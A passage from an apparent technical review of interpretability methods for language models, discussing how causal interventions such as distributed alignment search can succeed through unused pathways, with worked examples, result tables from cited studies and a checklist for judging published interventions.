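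Successful transfer also doesn't mean that two languages share the whole mechanism. English distinguishes only singular and plural, while Arabic, which wasn't tested, also has a dual for exactly two things. Boguraev and colleagues point out that the dual might weaken transfer from English to Arabic, but DAS would show only the weaker transfer, not how the model handles the dual.

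## When an intervention succeeds for the wrong reason

Most of the interventions described so far rely on the same inference. A researcher edits a hidden state to make it encode a plural subject, the model switches from *is* to *are*, and the researcher concludes that the model normally uses that part of the state to choose the verb. This inference can fail if the model never produces the edited state when processing ordinary sentences. The edit may then activate neurons that are otherwise inactive, and these may produce the expected verb through a pathway that plays no part in normal agreement.

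### A network with an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a very small example, a linear network with three hidden units. To apply it to agreement, let the input $x$ be +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and let the output $y$ be the preference for *are* over *is*. The network computes

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

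The first unit encodes number, but the output doesn't depend on that unit. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero. Only the third carries number to the output.

Now take a singular subject, with $h = (-1, 0, -1)$, and swap in the value from its plural partner, $(1, 0, 1)$, along the direction $a = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two states lie at −0.71 and 0.71 along $a$, so the swap moves the state by 1.41 in that direction, which adds $(1, 1, 0)$:

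$$h' = (0,\ 1,\ -1), \qquad y = 2 \cdot 1 - 1 = 1.$$

The network now gives the plural answer, although its third unit still encodes "singular". The first unit differs between the two sentences, and the swap wrote part of that difference into the second unit, which is never active in an ordinary run. Swapping only the first or only the second unit would have left the output unchanged. DAS could find this direction as easily as the third unit, because its training objective depends only on the output.

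Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the earlier task of predicting *Mary* when the sentence has mentioned *John* twice. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name came first. They searched both an MLP layer that previous work had found to contribute little to this task and the residual stream after it. The MLP layer has 3,072 hidden activations, which it compresses to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model.

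The table gives the average drop in the model's log-odds preference for the right name. A drop of 100% leaves no preference, and a larger drop means the model prefers the wrong name. For the residual stream, the "ignored part" is an approximation based on three attention heads known to use this information.

| What they swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
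| The same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on the part that the rest of the model does not use. Copying all of the layer's activations even strengthened the right answer slightly. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests.

Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the direction's existence doesn't depend on what the layer had learned. They expect the same problem in any MLP layer between a component that writes a feature to the residual stream and one that reads it. They therefore recommend searching the residual stream instead, and checking more than the final output.

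### How serious is the illusion?

Several of the researchers who developed DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) first object that the test for an illusion also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, the third unit actually carries number. Removing the part of its direction that the output ignores leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and swapping along this shorter vector has only 20% of the original effect.

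By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, so it does better on the test than the good one. If we rescale the vector to length 1, however, both directions keep their full effect. The test therefore can't identify the misleading direction in this network, with or without rescaling. The result from copying all of the MLP's activations is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on splitting a direction into parts.

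Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that removes nearly half of the preference matters even if it can't reverse the choice alone. This is a good reason to measure the log-odds. But the MLP direction would not have misled a researcher who required the edit to reverse most answers. The residual-stream direction reversed 74.8% of them.

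Their third objection concerns a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed single facts, such as the city of the Eiffel Tower. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that same pair, so the training could have found a direction that just produces one answer. This objection doesn't apply to the name experiment, where they tested on new names and sentence patterns.

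More fundamentally, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, and they think the interaction with other directions is worth discovering. But a researcher who wants to know how the model normally chooses a verb still has to separate the third unit's role from the second's.

### States that no sentence produces

Edits can create unusual states even without a trained direction. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the states after plural subjects fill a circle of radius 1, and two of these states lie at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ from the centre. Combining the first entry of the first state with the second entry of the second gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues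 proved that some swaps of this kind leave the region that normal states occupy unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

They also measured the problem in published methods. Adding the difference between class averages, rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping with a variant of DAS all moved the states away from their normal distribution.

Such a shift is harmless if later layers don't respond to it. For example, if only a feature's sign matters, reversing the feature and amplifying it fourfold may have the same effect as reversing it without changing its size. But the shift undermines a claim about the model's normal mechanism if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs don't use.

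Grant and colleagues built a small network in which the same edit can succeed for the right reason or the wrong one. They took two states of one class and added the difference between the class averages to each, as one might to turn singular states into plural ones. Both times, the output switched to the other class. One switch came from a unit that also responds to ordinary members of that class, while the other came entirely from a unit that is inactive on every ordinary input.

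An edit may also activate a pathway that doesn't change the output on the test sentences but causes errors in another context. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far edited states are from normal ones and repeating the test in different contexts.

Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by adding a penalty to DAS that pulls each edited state toward the average of ordinary states with the same feature values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the edits less accurate. In a synthetic task, directions with less divergence also transferred better to new classes. They caution that a hidden pathway could still be active despite the smaller divergence.

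### An edit flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS swaps values along directions in the hidden state. A researcher could make a more flexible edit by passing the hidden state through a nonlinear, reversible function, swapping some entries of the result, and reversing the function to get a new hidden state. This could find features that no single direction captures.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if nothing limits this function, it can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. The proof requires a few assumptions, most importantly that different inputs always produce different hidden states. Pimentel and colleagues used the same assumption to argue that hidden states preserve all the information in a sentence. Roughly, the function can recover the whole input from the state, compute the algorithm's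 answer after the swap, and construct a state that makes the network produce that answer. Because the function itself can compute the answer, a perfect match is no evidence of how the network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues also saw this in practice when they compared edits of increasing complexity in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, using the task of choosing between two names. An edit that used an eight-layer function succeeded almost every time throughout training, and even before it, when the weights were random. Linear edits came close to that success rate only in the fully trained model.

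Limiting edits to straight directions therefore makes a successful edit more informative, but it assumes that models encode features that way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how flexible the edit should be. Researchers had the same dispute about how complex a probe should be, though probes are a less powerful tool. The theorem doesn't show that a function trained on limited data will work on new examples, so Sutter and colleagues leave open whether testing for generalisation could solve the problem.

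Most of the agreement studies use linear directions, which protects them from the extreme case. But linearity alone isn't enough, because CausalGym found some DAS effects even in a model with random weights.

### Checking an edit with separate probes

A more direct check uses separate probes, as Canby and colleagues did for the edits to BERT described earlier. They trained the probes on sentences in which the subject's number was independent of the other noun's, and defined two measures, which take a simple form for singular and plural.

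Completeness measures how far the edit achieved its aim. If a probe gives the intended number a probability $p$ after the edit, then

$$\text{completeness} = \begin{cases} p & \text{for a reversal,} \\ 1 - 2\,|p - 0.5| & \text{for an erasure.} \end{cases}$$

For an erasure, $p$ can be the probability of either number, since the aim is an even split. Selectivity measures how well the edit preserved another property, here the number of the other noun. If a second probe gives "plural" a probability $q$ before the edit and $q'$ afterwards, then

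$$\text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{|q' - q|}{\max(q,\ 1 - q)}.$$

Suppose an edit of *the boy with the keys* should make *boy* plural. The first probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after the edit, so completeness is 0.9. The second probe's probability that *keys* is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so selectivity is $1 - 0.2/0.8 = 0.75$. Canby and colleagues define reliability as the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is 0.82 here. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but low reliability.

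The table compares six methods in BERT's final layer, each at the strength where it is most reliable. FGSM takes one gradient step, PGD takes 40, and AutoAttack combines several attacks. RLACE, like INLP, erases directions, but it finds them by training an eraser and a classifier against each other.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Reversal | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
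| FGSM | Probe gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Probe gradient | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Probe gradient | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that the probe still gave one grammatical number a probability of about 83% on average, perhaps partly because it was never trained on erased states.

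AlterRep did best with a strength of $\alpha = 0.1$, compared with the $\alpha = 4$ that the original study used. In the earlier two-entry example, $\alpha = 0.1$ moves the state 2.2 units and $\alpha = 4$ moves it 10. A weak reversal can therefore be enough, and Canby and colleagues found that stronger edits generally harmed the other noun's number more. AlterRep was the most reliable method only in layers 10 to 12, and gradient edits did better in earlier layers.

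More reliable edits generally lowered BERT's agreement accuracy more, as expected if BERT uses the subject's number. The gradient methods matched AlterRep's effect on accuracy only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they did more damage to information about the other noun's number. Measuring only the drop in accuracy would have made the gradient methods look as good as AlterRep.

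Other researchers have adopted these measures, including Khorasani and colleagues in tests on Llama 3 and Pythia-70M. The measures would probably expose the misleading swap in the three-unit network, because the third unit would still indicate "singular". But an edit could set the subject's number correctly and also activate a normally inactive neuron later in the model. The edit would score well on probes of the edited state even if that neuron caused the verb to change.

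### Planting hidden pathways in four models

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which successful edits rely on a hidden pathway, so Liu and Chen (2026) added such pathways themselves in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They used GPT-2 Small, Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B, and Qwen2.5 7B. Their two main tasks were choosing between *he* and *she*, and agreement with phrases like *The keys near the cabinet*. The agreement task combined 47 noun pairs with eight prepositions and included both singular and plural attractors.

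Each planted unit computes

$$\max(0,\ u \cdot x - b),$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP layer at the last word and $u$ is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set $b$ slightly above the highest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark sentence. The unit therefore outputs zero on all of them, and the model's choices stay the same. An edit that pushes $u \cdot x$ above $b$ activates the unit, which can then change the verb.

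They planted 24 units at a time, in four versions. In the first, the units were new neurons. The second fed extra input to one of the model's existing neurons, and the third to 64 of them. The fourth spread the input over 128 neurons and kept each within its normal range, so that only the combination of values was unusual.

They tested every edit with the planted units on and with them off. If an edit produced the intended answer only with the units on, they counted it as a false success. They carried out 1,405,500 interventions in total, including whole-state copies, shifts along the difference between class averages, and several kinds of DAS.

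They then looked for a way to identify the false successes without switching the planted units off. The obvious candidate is the distance between the edited state and the nearest ordinary state. Their alternative checks the neurons after the edit:

1. record the range of each later MLP neuron on ordinary sentences for which the model makes the same choice of verb number;
2. run the model with the edit and measure its preference for the chosen verb;
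3. run it again with every later neuron clamped to its recorded range;
4. divide the loss of preference by the model's typical preference on ordinary sentences.

If an edited model prefers *are* by 5 units, clamping reduces this preference to 1, and the typical preference is 4, the result is $(5 - 1)/4 = 1$. A value above 1 means that abnormal activity contributed more than the model's entire preference in a typical sentence.

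The table shows how well these checks worked on agreement, measured by AUC, which here is the probability that a false success scores higher than a genuine one. Guessing would give 0.5. "Out of range" covers the first three versions of the planted pathway.

| Model | Distance, out of range | Clamping, out of range | Distance, in range | Clamping, in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
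| Pythia-1.4B | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.60–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

The distance between edited and ordinary states was nearly useless for identifying false successes in the Pythia models. It was misleading in the other two models, where false successes were *closer* to ordinary states than genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, normal-looking edit can change the model's decision through a hidden pathway, while a genuine success often requires a larger edit. Reporting the distance, as Grant and colleagues recommend, therefore doesn't show whether a success is genuine.

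Clamping worked well when individual neurons left their normal range. This is partly due to the test's design, since clamping a newly planted neuron to zero is almost the same as switching it off. On the in-range version, which is a fairer test, clamping did much worse in the three larger models. A variant first moves the later activations toward combinations found in ordinary sentences. It raised the in-range AUC for agreement to between 0.75 and 0.85 in those models. For *he* and *she* in Qwen2.5, though, its AUC was 0.48, and no method reliably identified the false successes.

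### When DAS finds the planted pathway

DAS often learned to use the planted pathways when they were present during training. For the three out-of-range versions, the table gives the share of DAS's successes on agreement in which the pathway supplied more than half of the preference.

| Model | Share of DAS successes |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 46–47% |
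| Qwen2.5-7B | 47–76% |

For *he* and *she*, the share was 81–100% in all four models. Liu and Chen link GPT-2's low share on agreement to the strong natural signal for number, which makes DAS less likely to use a shortcut. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, they reduced the share from nearly 100% to under 5% by penalizing unusual activations in later layers. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

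These figures show that DAS will exploit a hidden pathway if one is available and easy to use, but not how often real models contain one. Liu and Chen therefore repeated the experiment on unmodified models and counted the successes that had a clamping score above 1. For whole-state copies, shifts between class averages, and ordinary DAS, the share was at most 0.8% in any model or task. For agreement, it rounded to 0.0% in all four models.

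They then deliberately made the search harder by barring DAS from the direction it had found before and from the one, four or 32 directions along which the states vary most. Any success had to come from other directions. In Pythia-6.9B, with the earlier direction and the single direction of greatest variation barred, the search still succeeded 841 times on agreement, and none of the successes looked suspicious. The model may simply encode number outside the barred directions too.

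Qwen2.5 gave different results. With one direction of greatest variation barred, 49 of its 154 agreement successes had scores above 1. With four barred, 47 of 155 did, and with 32 barred, only 2 of 55 did. All the suspicious cases came from edits at the last word before the verb and involved normally active neurons pushed outside their usual range. With one or four directions barred, restricted DAS reversed the verb in only about 6% of attempts, so the share of about 30% with scores above 1 is calculated from a small group of unusual edits.

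Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because clamping can also change how other components behave and so exaggerate the loss. The low figures elsewhere are also uncertain. On planted pathways in the agreement task, the same threshold caught 80 to 92% of false successes in the out-of-range versions but at most 1.5% in the in-range version. The method also clamps only MLP neurons at the last word, so it doesn't cover hidden pathways through attention. For agreement, the results make out-of-range false successes unlikely under standard edits, but they can't rule out in-range ones.

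### A checklist for published interventions

These five questions are useful for judging a study that edits hidden states.

1. Does the edit have a much larger effect than random directions of the same size and number? If not, the result may reflect general damage. Passing this test doesn't exclude a hidden pathway, because a random direction is unlikely to activate one.
2. Do sentences that should be unaffected stay the same? An edit to the subject's number should not change what the state encodes about the other noun, and an edit to a clause boundary should not affect sentences without that boundary.
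3. Does the edit work on constructions that the researchers didn't use to find it? The 18-neuron agreement circuit in Pythia-1b worked on Wikipedia sentences, for example, but much less well when an adverb preceded the verb.
4. How large is the edit compared with the difference between real singular and plural sentences? Swapping in a partner sentence's value stays within that difference along the chosen direction, while an amplified reversal can go far beyond it. A result is more convincing if it also holds for a weak edit.
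5. Did the researchers check what happened after the edit? They can clamp later neurons to their normal range, or compare the edit with copying the whole component. In the Pythia-1b circuit, swapping one dimension of the main attention head had about the same effect as swapping the whole head. In the misleading GPT-2 example, copying the whole MLP activation had no such effect.
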